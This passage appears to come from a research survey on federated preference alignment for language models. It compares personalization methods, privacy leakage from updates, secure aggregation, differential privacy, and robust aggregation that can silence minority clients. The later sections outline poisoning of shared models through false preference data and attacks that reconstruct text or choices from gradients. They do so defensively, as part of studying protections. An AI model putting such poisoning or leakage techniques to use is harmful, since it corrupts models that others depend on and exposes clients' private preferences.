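| FedVPL | 66.82 / 89.15 | 56.41 / 84.34 | 53.25 / 80.42 |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.21 / 96.34 | 64.48 / 95.12 | 60.15 / 92.45 |

FedVPA-GP scored highest in every comparison, and with 100 clients it beat FedBiscuit by about 16 points on each measure. With that many clients, the judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained with FedBiscuit on helpfulness. All the methods did worse with more clients because each client had less data, but FedVPA-GP's harmlessness score fell by only 4 points.

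Koo and colleagues say that FedVPL's latent variable collapsed, and their plots show the two groups of clients mixed together. A collapsed model should perform like a pooled one, yet with 100 clients FedVPL beat FedBiscuit by 10 points on helpfulness, compared with 17 for FedVPA-GP. Either FedVPL's $z$ still carried useful information, or much of the improvement over FedBiscuit came from other differences between the systems. The plots for FedVPA-GP show two clearly separate groups, but its orthogonal loss pulls each client towards one of two distant points, so some separation was bound to appear.

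Another experiment used ten of 20 clients for training. For the other ten, the system inferred $z$ from their local data without changing the model. FedVPA-GP scored 65.28 per cent on helpfulness and 94.25 on harmlessness for the training clients, and 63.16 and 91.23 for the new ones. FedVPL's scores dropped from 56.23 and 83.82 to 49.25 and 75.21. The new clients had the same two kinds of preference as the training clients, so the experiment is evidence that the method can place a new client in a known group, but it doesn't show whether the method can recognize a new kind of preference.

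The uneven splits are more relevant to minorities. Koo and colleagues ran these with Qwen-2 and ten clients.

| Clients: helpfulness / harmlessness | FedBiscuit: helpful / harmless | FedVPA-GP: helpful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 51.24 / 70.24 | 68.25 / 87.23 |
| 2 / 8 | 44.15 / 78.21 | 64.88 / 90.32 |

Being in the minority lowered either group's score by about 3 points under FedVPA-GP and 7 or 8 under FedBiscuit. This is the most encouraging result for small groups. It is slightly surprising because the server divides clients evenly between the two prototypes, so in an 8 to 2 split at least three majority clients must share a prototype with the minority. Ten clients is the easiest setting, because each client holds a tenth of the data. A small group whose members also have few preference pairs each would be a harder test.

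### Two known types of client

These experiments had exactly two kinds of client, and Koo and colleagues chose two prototypes to match. In practice, the number of kinds would not be known in advance. With the four groups in Kim and colleagues' simulations, two prototypes would have to combine groups with opposite tastes. Koo and colleagues leave larger numbers of prototypes to future work.

It is also unclear how much the two kinds of client conflicted. They held different pairs, so clients from opposite groups never judged the same two answers. A single selector could in principle learn to prefer the helpful answer to an ordinary question and the harmless answer to a dangerous one. A stricter test would give the policy the same prompt twice, once with a $z$ from each group, and check whether each answer suits the client it is meant for.

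The language-model judge is another reason for doubt. In the prompt that Koo and colleagues publish, the judge is told to choose the answer that is "more helpful and harmless", which combines both standards in one question. If they used that prompt for both columns, the two win rates differ in their test questions but not in the standard applied. They also give a limit of 30 samples per evaluation. At that size, a single evaluation has a standard error of about 9 points if the true win rate is 60 per cent. The reported margins are around 2 points, so the figures presumably average several evaluations.

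In FedVPA-GP, each participating client uploads the mean and variance of its $z$ along with its model update, and the server passes these summaries on to the clients in the next round. The method works best when the summaries clearly reveal which kind of preference a client has.

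## One shared starting model, adapted by each client

The server can train one global model with all clients and let each client adapt it, rather than preparing something for each kind of client as it does with clusters and latent variables. Each client downloads the global model and trains its own copy on its own preference pairs, without uploading anything further. Since the global model is only a starting point, its accuracy before local training matters less than how quickly a client can correct it.

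By that standard, the cancelling of opposite preferences can be useful. When the teacher's and the immunologist's judgments cancel, the averaged reward model works for neither of them at first, but Kim and colleagues found that a few steps of local training can make such a model accurate for each of them.

### What clients with opposite tastes learn together

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of about 52,000 prompts. The answers differed in reading level for half of the prompts and in humour for the rest. Each of the 40 simulated clients had 650 pairs of each kind, including 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The four groups of clients covered every combination of tastes in reading level and humour. Every reward model was Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, plus a LoRA adapter.

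The researchers compared three ways of producing the starting model: FedAvg, central training on everybody's pooled pairs, and central training of a separate model for each of the four true groups. A real server could not build the separate models because it would not know the groups. The table gives the share of test pairs that each approach predicted correctly before local training and after ten local steps. The starting models had 200 rounds of federated training or the equivalent.

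| Starting model | Four groups of 10 clients | Groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 50.40% → 93.45% | 61.80% → 61.75% |
| Pooled central model | 50.45% → 52.15% | 59.85% → 60.50% |
| Central model for each true group | 92.20% → 91.45% | 92.10% → 91.50% |
| FedAvg with balanced sampling of groups | not needed | 54.95% → 92.35% |

With equal groups, ten adaptation steps took the FedAvg model from chance accuracy to higher accuracy than the models built on the true groups. That is a third of the steps a client takes in a single round of federated training. At the same batch size of 16, ten steps cover about 160 preference pairs.

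Kim and colleagues' explanation is that, to fit its own pairs, each client's copy has to learn to recognize which answer is simpler or funnier and then to favour one side. All the clients need the same recognition, so averaging their copies strengthens it, while their opposite preferences cancel out. The teacher who downloads the averaged model gets one that can already detect reading level and only has to train it which level to prefer. A client that trained alone had to learn both, and in a later set of runs such clients reached only 49.95 per cent after ten steps and 58.05 per cent after eighty.

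### How far the wrong predictions have to move

The second column of the table shows the weakness of this design. When 30 of the 40 clients preferred elementary answers, ten local steps did not improve the FedAvg model. The averaged model had settled on one side of each question, and its accuracy of 61.80 per cent was very close to the 62.5 per cent that a model would score in this population by always picking the elementary answer and the humorous one.

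The reward margin measures the size of that commitment. It is the score of the answer the client preferred minus the score of the other, so a negative margin means a wrong prediction. With equal groups, FedAvg's wrong predictions had an average margin of −2.34, equivalent to giving the client's actual choice a 9 per cent chance, and ten local steps corrected 92 per cent of them. With unequal groups, the average was −27.02, or a chance of about one in 500 billion. A local step still moved 97 per cent of the wrong predictions in the right direction, but ten steps corrected only 2 per cent because their margins were, on average, more than ten times as far from zero.

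Kim and colleagues also measured how flat the loss is around each starting model. Training moves a model along its gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction that changes the loss fastest. Their measure, the gradient quotient, moves the model one step and compares the new gradient with the old one, component by component:

$$GQ=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\frac{g_k(\theta-\eta g(\theta))}{g_k(\theta)}-1\right|$$

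Here $g_k$ is one of the $n$ components of the client's gradient $g$, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\eta$ is the step size. A score of 0 means the next step points in the same direction as the last, so the steps add up. If the score is above 1, the typical component changes by more than its own size, so later steps can undo earlier ones. FedAvg scored 0.10 with equal groups and 0.72 with unequal groups, while the pooled model scored 1.14 with equal groups.

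Small margins, a flat loss and fast adaptation occurred together in these runs, which fits the explanation but does not show which of them matters. Kim and colleagues did not try dividing all of a committed model's scores by ten, which would shrink every margin without changing the model's accuracy. If the model then adapted quickly, the advantage would come from smaller scores and not from federated averaging.

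The pooled model's failure is also less informative than it looks. With equal groups, its wrong predictions had an average margin of −15.77, which gives an average loss of about 7.8 on test pairs, compared with 0.69 for a model that gave both answers in a pair the same score. The pooled model was therefore far too confident, perhaps because it had memorized its training labels. There were 26,000 prompts of each kind, exactly 40 times 650, which suggests that each prompt went to only one client and so no training pair appeared with opposite labels. Gentler central training might have produced a much better starting point.

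FedAvg's lead over pooled training grew as clients took more local steps between averages, but a learning rate ten times smaller largely removed that pattern. For the lead to grow, each client's copy apparently has to move some distance before the server averages it. This movement, known as client drift, also distorts a global model meant for direct use.

### How FedGD balances the groups

The last row of the table comes from a small change to FedAvg. In each round, the server drew one client from each true group and a fifth at random from all clients. This raised the average share of participants who preferred PhD-level answers from 25 to 45 per cent. The wrong predictions then had an average margin of −3.65, and ten local steps were again enough.

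In practice, the groups are not known in advance, so Kim and colleagues built FedGD to find them during the first half of the rounds. The server keeps several expert models, four in the main experiments, and assigns clients to them at random. Every 20 rounds, each client joins the expert with the lowest loss on that client's validation pairs, as in FedBiscuit. The server then resets every expert to a common reference model, an equal-weight average of the latest clients' copies, so that no expert retains what it learned from clients who have left. In the simulation with unequal groups, the assignments settled by about round 100 and matched the true groups exactly.

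At the halfway point, the server freezes the groups and discards the experts and the reference model. It starts a new reward model and draws clients so that each group is equally likely to appear. It then averages within each group, weighting clients by amount of data, and averages the groups with equal weight. Suppose a round includes two clients from one group, with 600 and 200 pairs, and one client from another group with 100. FedAvg would give them weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, while FedGD gives them 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5.

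Accuracy was lower when the second half continued from the reference model instead of starting afresh. After ten local steps, it was 87.95 per cent rather than 94.55 with equal groups, and 91.00 rather than 92.35 with unequal ones. Kim and colleagues think the reference model retains biases from the early rounds, when the groups were still wrong.

The number of experts mattered little. With only two, FedGD divided the clients by reading level and ignored humour, yet still reached 91.00 per cent. This was an easy case, because humour was already evenly split and only reading level needed balancing. If both had been uneven, two groups might not have been enough.

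### Longer training and real annotators

In the main comparison, every federated method ran for 400 rounds, and FedGD used half of its rounds to find the groups. The real clients were 34 of the people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Each cell shows accuracy after the stated number of local steps.

| Method | Equal groups, 10 / 80 steps | Unequal groups, 10 / 80 steps | Real annotators, 240 steps |
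|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 49.95 / 58.05 | 51.30 / 58.70 | 54.59 |
| Pooled central model | 53.70 / 55.40 | 56.90 / 62.60 | 61.00 |
| Central model for each true group | 92.15 / 91.60 | 91.70 / 91.60 | unknown groups |
| FedBiscuit | 66.90 / 71.45 | 77.85 / 80.80 | 57.06 |
| FedAvg | 92.45 / 94.70 | 90.55 / 93.80 | 63.00 |
| FedGD | 94.55 / 94.30 | 92.35 / 93.75 | 64.41 |

Ordinary FedAvg largely recovered from the imbalance when trained for 400 rounds. With unequal groups, its accuracy after ten steps was 90.55 per cent, compared with 61.75 at 200 rounds, and after eighty steps it matched FedGD. Kim and colleagues conclude that imbalance slows training without preventing it. The model at round 200 may instead have been unlucky, since each round's model depends heavily on which five clients the server has just drawn. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the results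 in this table come from a single random seed. Either way, the practical reason to use FedGD is faster adaptation on the client's device rather than a better final model.

FedGD beat FedAvg by 1.41 points on real annotators. There were 50 test pairs for each of 34 people, so the margin amounts to 24 pairs out of 1,700. The choice of test pairs alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 points. FedGD also came first with two larger base models, by 1.76 points with Qwen-1.5B and 0.88 with Gemma-2B. This is mildly encouraging, although the annotators were the same people each time.

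Personalization itself helped little here. On Gemma-2B, 240 local steps raised the FedAvg model from 71.29 to 71.47 per cent, a difference of three pairs. These annotators' tastes may have differed too little for local training to help much. Large gains on simulated clients with exactly opposite tastes are therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary users would gain.

The finding that one starting model beats several also calls for caution. FedBiscuit's low scores may be partly due to its averaging rule, which barely changes a selector in each round. The models for the true groups were trained centrally, so comparing them with FedAvg changes both the grouping and the training method.

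The thesis *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* fills this gap by including a federated model for each true group, and it concludes that a single model consistently gave the best personalized accuracy. But the thesis is an earlier version of the same research, not a replication. It has the same first author, the same four groups and the same test of learning rates, and the university approved it in December 2025.

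All these figures measure how well a reward model predicts a client's choices. Nobody in these experiments received an answer from a personalized chatbot. A client could use its reward model to pick the best of several answers from a shared chatbot, without further training. With two answers, a reward model with the 64 per cent accuracy measured on real annotators would pick the preferred one 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for picking at random.

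### Keeping some weights private throughout

A client can also keep part of the model local from the start, so that the server never averages it. Two recent systems take opposite approaches to which weights should capture what clients have in common and which should capture their differences.

Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *FedPDPO*, have clients share a LoRA adapter and keep three other parts private. The output head turns the model's internal features into probabilities for the next word. The reward head turns the same features into a score for the whole answer. A small bottleneck adapter sits between the shared layers and the two heads and adjusts the features for that client. The training loss adds the reward head's opinion to the usual DPO comparison:

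$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\mathrm{DPO}}+w\,s\,\Delta_{\mathrm{head}})\big)\big]$$

$\Delta_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is how much the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{head}}$ is how much higher the reward head scores the preferred answer. The factor $s$ brings the two to a similar size, and the weight $w$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. In each round, a client trains its private components while the shared adapter is fixed, then trains the adapter while the private components are fixed. It uploads only the adapter.

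With DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter language model, each client sends only 0.3 million parameters, or roughly 1.2 megabytes. But the client has to train and store about 39 million, almost half as many as the whole language model contains. Nearly all of the 39 million belong to the output head.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often a client's model gave a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one in unseen pairs, and averaged the results over five seeds. The best competing method was always another personalized federated method.

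| Clients | FedDPO | Best rival | FedPDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clients, film reviews divided by difficulty | 76.45% | 80.43% | 85.23% |
| 11 clients, code divided by programming language | 84.09% | 88.25% | 92.80% |
| 3 clients, each with a different dataset | 68.30% | 70.61% | 73.44% |

The gains are consistent, but they come from tests in which clients had different data and the same preferences. All the film-review clients preferred positive reviews, though some had pairs that were harder to tell apart, and all the code clients preferred secure code. A single good model could in principle have satisfied every client in either test. The competing methods were also all federated, so the results do not show how much a client gains over training alone. Removing the reward head lowered accuracy on the film reviews from 85.23 to 81.94 per cent, which supports including one, but Zhu and colleagues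 did not test whether it has to be private.

Jiang and Sarkar's pFedDPO instead keeps the adapters private because, they argue, averaging them would mix incompatible preferences. Each client trains its adapter and the shared base weights together. The adapter should absorb that client's peculiarities, so that the base updates it uploads are more like those of other clients. The drawback is that each client uploads about 330 megabytes per round for the same DistilGPT2 model.

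Jiang and Sarkar prove that training then converges. Their convergence bound replaces the clients' full disagreement with the part their adapters fail to absorb, plus a penalty for adapters that have not finished training. The remaining disagreement is smaller than the full disagreement only under further conditions, mainly that the clients' adapters change the model in similar directions. The adapters in their experiments modify only the attention layers, so they cannot absorb disagreement that arises elsewhere in the model.

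The experiments offer almost no evidence about personalization. Five clients had 120 pairs each. Jiang and Sarkar describe the clients' data as heterogeneous, but list random partitioning among the study's limitations. They also measured accuracy on the same pairs they used for training. On Reddit answers, pFedDPO scored about 0.80 and ordinary FedDPO about 0.82. On HH-RLHF, pFedDPO scored about 0.95 and FedDPO about 0.92. The clearest advantage of pFedDPO was a smaller gradient at the end of training, which shows that training had stabilized but doesn't show that any client got better answers.

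### Twenty examples per client

The clients in the FedGD simulation had about 1,200 training pairs each, far more than most people would supply. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) limits each client to 20 examples. Its method, APO, trains an aligner, a small add-on that adjusts a language model's answers.

In APO, each client weights several objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, by importance, and training tries to reduce the largest weighted loss. For a client that gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, the two are balanced when the loss on helpfulness is a quarter of the loss on safety. Until then, the objective with the larger weighted loss is the bottleneck. An update must not increase the bottleneck's loss, but it may increase the other losses by a limited amount.

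The server groups clients whose weighted losses rank in the same order and who need similar corrections, and builds a starting model for each group. To simulate later adaptation, clients briefly train their group's model on small samples of their data, and the server uses the resulting changes to improve the starting model. This trains the model specifically to be a good starting point, whereas FedAvg produces one only as a by-product.

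Yang and colleagues tested APO with two three-billion-parameter models on two datasets. A separate reward model scored the answers by each client's stated weights. APO's four average scores were 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the best alternative's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.2-3B on a dataset scored for helpfulness and safety, the original model scored 0.72, an adapted FedAvg model 0.76 and APO 0.83. In a preliminary test with 15 clients, hypervolume, which measures how good a range of trade-offs the models cover, was 0.820 when clients began from a shared start and 0.728 when they trained alone.

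APO uses several starting models and FedGD uses one, and the experiments do not show which is better. APO's lead over the single FedAvg starting model reflects both grouping and rehearsal. The test that isolates grouping compares two ways of forming groups, and APO's averaged 0.72 while grouping by the stated weights alone averaged 0.70. The preferences of APO's clients were also milder than those in the FedGD simulation. The clients weighted helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness differently, but none wanted a less truthful answer.

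### Clients too small to adapt

Yang and colleagues' theory shows what a good start can and cannot do for a client with little data. In simplified form, the expected shortfall from a model trained on plenty of the client's data satisfies

$$\text{shortfall after } K \text{ steps}\;\le\;(1-c)^K\,\Delta_0+\frac{N}{S}$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the shortfall of the starting model, $c$ is the fraction removed at each step, $S$ is the number of examples per step and $N$ reflects how noisy they are. A better start reduces the first term. It does nothing for the second, and neither do extra steps. The theory also assumes fresh examples at every step, which a client with 20 in total does not have.

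The number of pairs a client needs depends on how much the shared model still has to learn about its preferences. Suppose the model already recognizes reading level, and a client misclicks on one pair in five. With three relevant pairs, there is about a 10 per cent chance that most of them favour the wrong reading level. With nine, the chance is about 2 per cent. But a real client has many preferences and needs relevant pairs for each, since a pair about reading level doesn't show whether the client likes jokes.

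Local training can also make a model worse. On the real annotators, FedBiscuit's models fell from 59.12 per cent to 57.06 per cent after 240 local steps. A client can guard against this by testing on held-out pairs, but a client with few pairs can hardly spare any. Kim and colleagues included only annotators with at least 100 comparisons in each of three parts of the dataset, so their results do not cover the smallest clients. Inferring a latent variable would avoid local training, but *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* identifies scarce local data as a cause of posterior collapse.

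A client that cannot adapt the starting model has to use it as it is, and FedGD's is designed not to favour any group's preferences. With unequal groups, it ranked only 54.95 per cent of pairs correctly before adaptation, while FedBiscuit's cluster models ranked 78.45 per cent correctly. FedGD trains models for its groups in the first half of training and then discards them. Keeping them for clients too small to adapt would be an obvious addition.

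Ten local steps on a half-billion-parameter reward model take little compute compared with the federated training that precedes them. Finding the groups takes more work, because every client has to download and test every expert each time the clients are regrouped. With 40 clients and four experts, ten regroupings take 1,600 downloads, on top of the 2,000 in 400 ordinary rounds. Kim and colleagues describe FedGD's communication per round as equal to FedAvg's, but that comparison leaves out the regrouping downloads. Their number grows with the total number of clients, not just the number taking part in each round, so the method is better suited to forty hospitals than to a million phones.

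### Personal models that agree with their users

A model trained on one person's choices may learn to tell that person what they already think. If a supporter of the car ban prefers answers that back the ban, local training will produce more of them, and no other client's pairs will counteract this. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge a version of this risk, which is that private adapters could hold harmful or biased preferences that averaging would have moderated. The experiments in this section could not have detected the problem because they score a model by its fit to the client's own choices or stated priorities. A model that only confirmed a client's opinions could get a perfect score.

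One reply is that the averaged model also favors one side. Ordinary policy training can turn the town's 60 to 40 split into a model that almost always answers in favor of the ban. Supporters already hear their own view from that model, so giving every resident a personal model would change the answers almost only for opponents, who had heard only the majority's view. Even so, each side would hear less of the other's case from personal models than from a model that set out both.

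That points to a compromise in which the shared model determines what an answer covers and the personal model determines how it is presented. A resident's reward model could pick the shortest or plainest of several answers that all give both sides of the argument. A system can follow preferences about reading level and humour, the tastes in the FedGD simulation, without much harm. But preference pairs don't separate presentation from content. The answer a client prefers may be both plainer and closer to its politics, and local training will reinforce both. Somebody would have to remove the pairs that depend on contested opinions, and only the client has them.

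Jiang and Sarkar recommend monitoring the content of private adapters or auditing them periodically. This is awkward in their design because the server never receives the adapters and, as they point out, cannot inspect them. An auditor could instead ask each client's finished model a fixed set of questions, but only if the client agreed to reveal the model's answers.

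## Privacy, manipulation and the treatment of unusual clients

A server can protect a minority only if it can detect the minority and measure how well the model serves it. APPA collects scores from every group, FedGD identifies clients with similar preferences, and FedVPA-GP circulates summaries of clients' preferences. Privacy methods hide this kind of information. The usual defences against malicious clients discard contributions that look unusual, including those from clients with rare preferences.

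### What an upload gives away

Keeping preference pairs on the client does not fully hide them. *TIGER* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct a client's text from its update. Small uploads can also leak text. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered the words of a news item from a LoRA update, and its attack still worked on adapters with a rank of only 4. That test used BERT, which is far smaller than the language models used in chatbots. Clients who upload the result of many local steps should be harder to attack.

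With DPO, the choice itself leaves a clear trace. For one preference pair, the gradient is

$$g=-\beta\,\psi\,v,\qquad v=\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

where $\psi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that reversing the client's choice only changes $\psi$ to $\psi-1$, which turns the gradient round along the same line. Anyone who knows the prompt and both answers can compute $v$ and read the choice from the gradient's direction. An upload that combines many pairs is harder to read, but the finished model leaks too. After ordinary DPO, an attacker guessing people's choices gained 7 to 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on new ones.

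A group's scores reveal its opinions even without an attack. Suppose the score is 1 minus the absolute difference between the policy's stated share of yes answers and the group's own share. If the policy states 50 per cent support for the car ban and the group returns 0.9, the group's share is either 40 or 60 per cent. If the policy then states 80 per cent and the group returns 0.8, the group's share must be 60 per cent. In APPA, the server would learn the predictor's estimate of the group's opinion. That hardly matters for a country whose survey results are public, but could matter a great deal for a small congregation or the staff of one clinic.

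The server can infer a client's likely preferences from its cluster assignment because it also holds the cluster's model. It can use that model to compare answers on any topic and infer that the cluster's members probably lean the same way. It can make similar inferences from FedVPA-GP's latent summaries by feeding them to the selector. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* describes preference data as reflecting personal, cultural and political nuances, so a summary that captures them well is a compact profile of the client.

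Privacy risk also varies between clients, which *FinP* (2025) treats as a fairness problem. In one experiment, its remedy cut the success rate of attempts to trace a record to its client from 41 to 32 per cent and improved the model's accuracy.

### Showing the server only a sum

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' uploads and nothing more about any one of them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observes that federated averaging needs only the total of the updates and the total number of examples.

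*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a protocol that hides each client's value with random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients want to send 5, 2 and −4. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 17, −8 and 30, the clients send 14, 15 and −26. Each upload is meaningless alone, but together they add up to 3, the same total as the original values. Real protocols also let the server remove the masks of clients who drop out. The server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, and *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) puts the practical limit at hundreds of users per sum.

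Methods that treat clients differently fit this scheme less well.

| Method | What the server uses | Is a plain sum enough? |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Weighted updates | Yes |
| Raising losses to a power | Updates weighted by each client's own loss | Yes, if clients apply the weights |
| APPA | Each group's scores and history | Yes, after changes |
| Min rule | The lowest score | No |
| FedGD and FedBiscuit | Each client's cluster | No |
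| FedVPA-GP | Each client's mean and variance | No |

The formulas that Srewa and colleagues use in APPA could run on sums instead of separate scores. Each group $g$ could keep its own history $h_g$ and send a masked $e^{(1-h_g)/T}$. The server would broadcast the total, and each group would use it to calculate its own weight $\alpha_g$. For each answer, the group would then send masked copies of its score $r_g$, the score's square and $e^{\alpha_g r_g}$. The server could compute the fairness index and the combined reward from the sums of these alone. But each group would set its own weight, and nobody could check it.

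A sum also hides little when few clients contribute to it. If two members of a three-member cluster share their uploads with each other, they can subtract both from the sum and recover the third. This is easiest in the clusters that protect small groups. Secure aggregation also does not limit what can be learned from the combined result. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructs text from gradients that already combine several examples, and *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that hiding individual updates does not limit what the released model reveals.

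### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy does limit what the model reveals. A training method $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one protected unit, and any set $O$ of possible results,

$$P[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in O]+\delta$$

Leaving aside the small allowance $\delta$, seeing the result can change an observer's odds on any fact about the protected unit by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This factor is 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and almost 9 million when it is 16. The standard training method, DP-SGD, clips each gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise proportional to that maximum.

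Privacy protection can cover one preference pair, one person or a whole institution. Protecting an institution typically reduces accuracy more, and it creates a more basic problem for an unusual client. Client-level privacy guarantees that the model would be much the same if any one client had not taken part. If a hospital is the only client with a particular preference, a strong guarantee prevents the shared model from following it.

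Clipping can shift a model towards the majority before any noise is added. Take the seven clients who always choose A and the three who always choose B, with a model consisting of one reward gap. The length of each client's gradient is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that client's choice. Without clipping, training settles at 70 per cent for A, where the majority's gradients have length 0.3 and the minority's have length 0.7. Clipping gradients at 0.3 shortens the minority's by more than half and leaves the majority's unchanged, so the model now settles at 87 per cent for A.

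Noise matters more when a small group has its own model. If the noise on a sum of updates has a standard deviation of 2, the noise in the average is 0.02 for a cluster of 100 clients and 0.4 for a cluster of five.

Tory, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection*, measured this kind of harm on network attacks, some of them very rare. Moving from no privacy to an $\varepsilon$ of 1 lowered the overall detection score from 0.95 to 0.74. The detection rate for the worst-detected type fell from 75 per cent of the best type's rate to about 20 per cent. Private training with a learning rate suited to non-private training had an overall score of only 0.007, so some of the apparent harm from privacy was due to poor tuning. The rarest type had only five examples. Every private run also used the median to combine updates, so the experiment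 does not show how much harm the noise would do under plain averaging.

Central training provides direct evidence on preference losses. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked unseen pairs correctly.

| Method | What it protects | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | none | 64.8% |
| DP-SGD | The whole record | 16 | 55% |
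| Randomly reversed choices | The choice | 1 | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | The choice | 1 | 63.6% |
| PrivDPO | The choice | 0.5 | 59.4% |

DP-SGD learned very little even with weak privacy, and training took six times as long. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that DPO with a private version of the AdamW optimizer outperforms earlier methods based on DP-SGD.

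Jiang, Xiao and colleagues propose PrivDPO, which adds randomness only along the line $v$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, it replaces $\psi$ with $\psi+0.58$ in 73 per cent of cases and with $\psi-1.58$ in the rest. The average is exactly $\psi$, so the noise cancels over many pairs. Its $\varepsilon$ is not comparable with DP-SGD's, because PrivDPO leaves the prompt and the answers unprotected. That suits public prompts but not a clinician's questions about patients. The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. For a client with 100 pairs that all show the same preference, the combined guarantee weakens to an $\varepsilon$ of 100, which is practically no protection. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues leave the protection of whole users to future work.

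In their vision paper, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar argue that noise should harm DPO more than ordinary fine-tuning, because DPO's gradient is the difference of two similar quantities. They conjecture that the number of preference pairs each client needs is proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$, where $d$ is the size of the adapter and $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the policy separates two answers. Halving $\varepsilon$ would then quadruple the number of pairs. The formula cannot be quite right as printed, because $\Delta$ is zero when training starts, which would make the required number infinite. Their federated test had 60 held-out pairs, and more noise sometimes gave better results, which they attribute to chance. The effect of differential privacy on minority clients in federated preference training therefore remains unmeasured.

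### When the defence removes the minority

A malicious client can submit false preferences to change the shared model, an attack called poisoning. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar cite a finding that poisoning 0.5 per cent of instruction-tuning data can significantly alter a model's behaviour. Robust aggregation is meant to limit the damage by replacing the average with a rule that ignores outlying updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. Krum, which is designed for at most $q$ malicious clients out of $n$, adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-q-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total.

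Suppose ten clients all report their preferences sincerely. The seven who prefer A send updates between 0.9 and 1.1, and the three who prefer B send updates between −1.1 and −0.9. The average is about 0.4, so the minority still slows the movement towards A. The median is about 0.95. With $q$ at 3, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its five nearest neighbours. For a client who prefers B, three of those neighbours prefer A and are each about 2 away, so the score is roughly 11. Clients who prefer A have scores near zero because their five nearest neighbours also prefer A, so Krum keeps one of their updates.

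The loss builds up over the rounds. Averaging stops at 70 per cent for A, where the two groups' updates balance. With the median, the middle client's update always widens the reward gap, so the gap grows for as long as training continues and the minority's share of the answers approaches zero, even when $\beta$ is 1.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that robust aggregation rules can ignore honest data. They trained digit recognizers on 20 clients with unequal data and no attackers. Averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, but Krum reached 89.9 and the median 80.4, because these two robust rules learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. When a fifth of the clients were malicious and copied an honest client, no filter could distinguish the copies from the original. Krum's accuracy fell to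 37 per cent, while averaging still reached 93.

Their remedy puts the updates into random buckets, averages each bucket, and applies the robust rule to the results. In the example of seven and three, suppose the updates are exactly 1 and −1 and each bucket holds two clients. The median is then 0 two-thirds of the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.33, compared with 0.4 under plain averaging. The minority regains the influence it had under plain averaging, and slightly more in this example. Bucketing also weakens protection, because one malicious client corrupts its whole bucket. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that with buckets of two, the share of corrupted inputs can double, and that in some rounds bucketing may not make the inputs any more alike.

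Robust rules also conflict with secure aggregation. *CQSA* (2026) notes that a server which sees only the sum of client updates cannot easily detect malicious clients. *PriRoAgg* (2024) seeks a compromise in which the server learns only the combined statistics that a robust rule needs. This would protect a minority's privacy, but the rule could still discard the minority's update.

### Sincere dissent and poisoning

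Jiang, Liu and Sarkar claim that poisoning and sincere disagreement can be statistically indistinguishable. They compare a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both might prefer the same answers, which would make their updates the same.

If an attacker submits the same preference pairs that a sincere community would have submitted, no test of the data can tell the two apart. The server operator has to find out some other way whether any real people hold the preference.

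Work from 2025 and 2026 partly addresses this problem. *FLARE* (2025) acknowledges that fixed robust rules can penalize honest clients with rare data, and instead builds a reputation for each client over time. This should catch erratic attackers, but a patient attacker can be as consistent as a sincere minority. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives the server a small trusted dataset and needs only one honest client besides. Its method beat the median and Krum on image recognition when attackers reversed or corrupted labels. Images have correct labels, but in preference data the immunologist's labels look reversed to the teacher, and a trusted dataset would settle their disagreement in favour of whoever wrote it.

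*FedTilt* (2025) aims for both fairness between clients and robustness to persistent outliers by adjusting how much influence high losses have. But an underserved minority and a persistent attacker can have equally high losses, in which case a rule based only on losses must treat them the same way.

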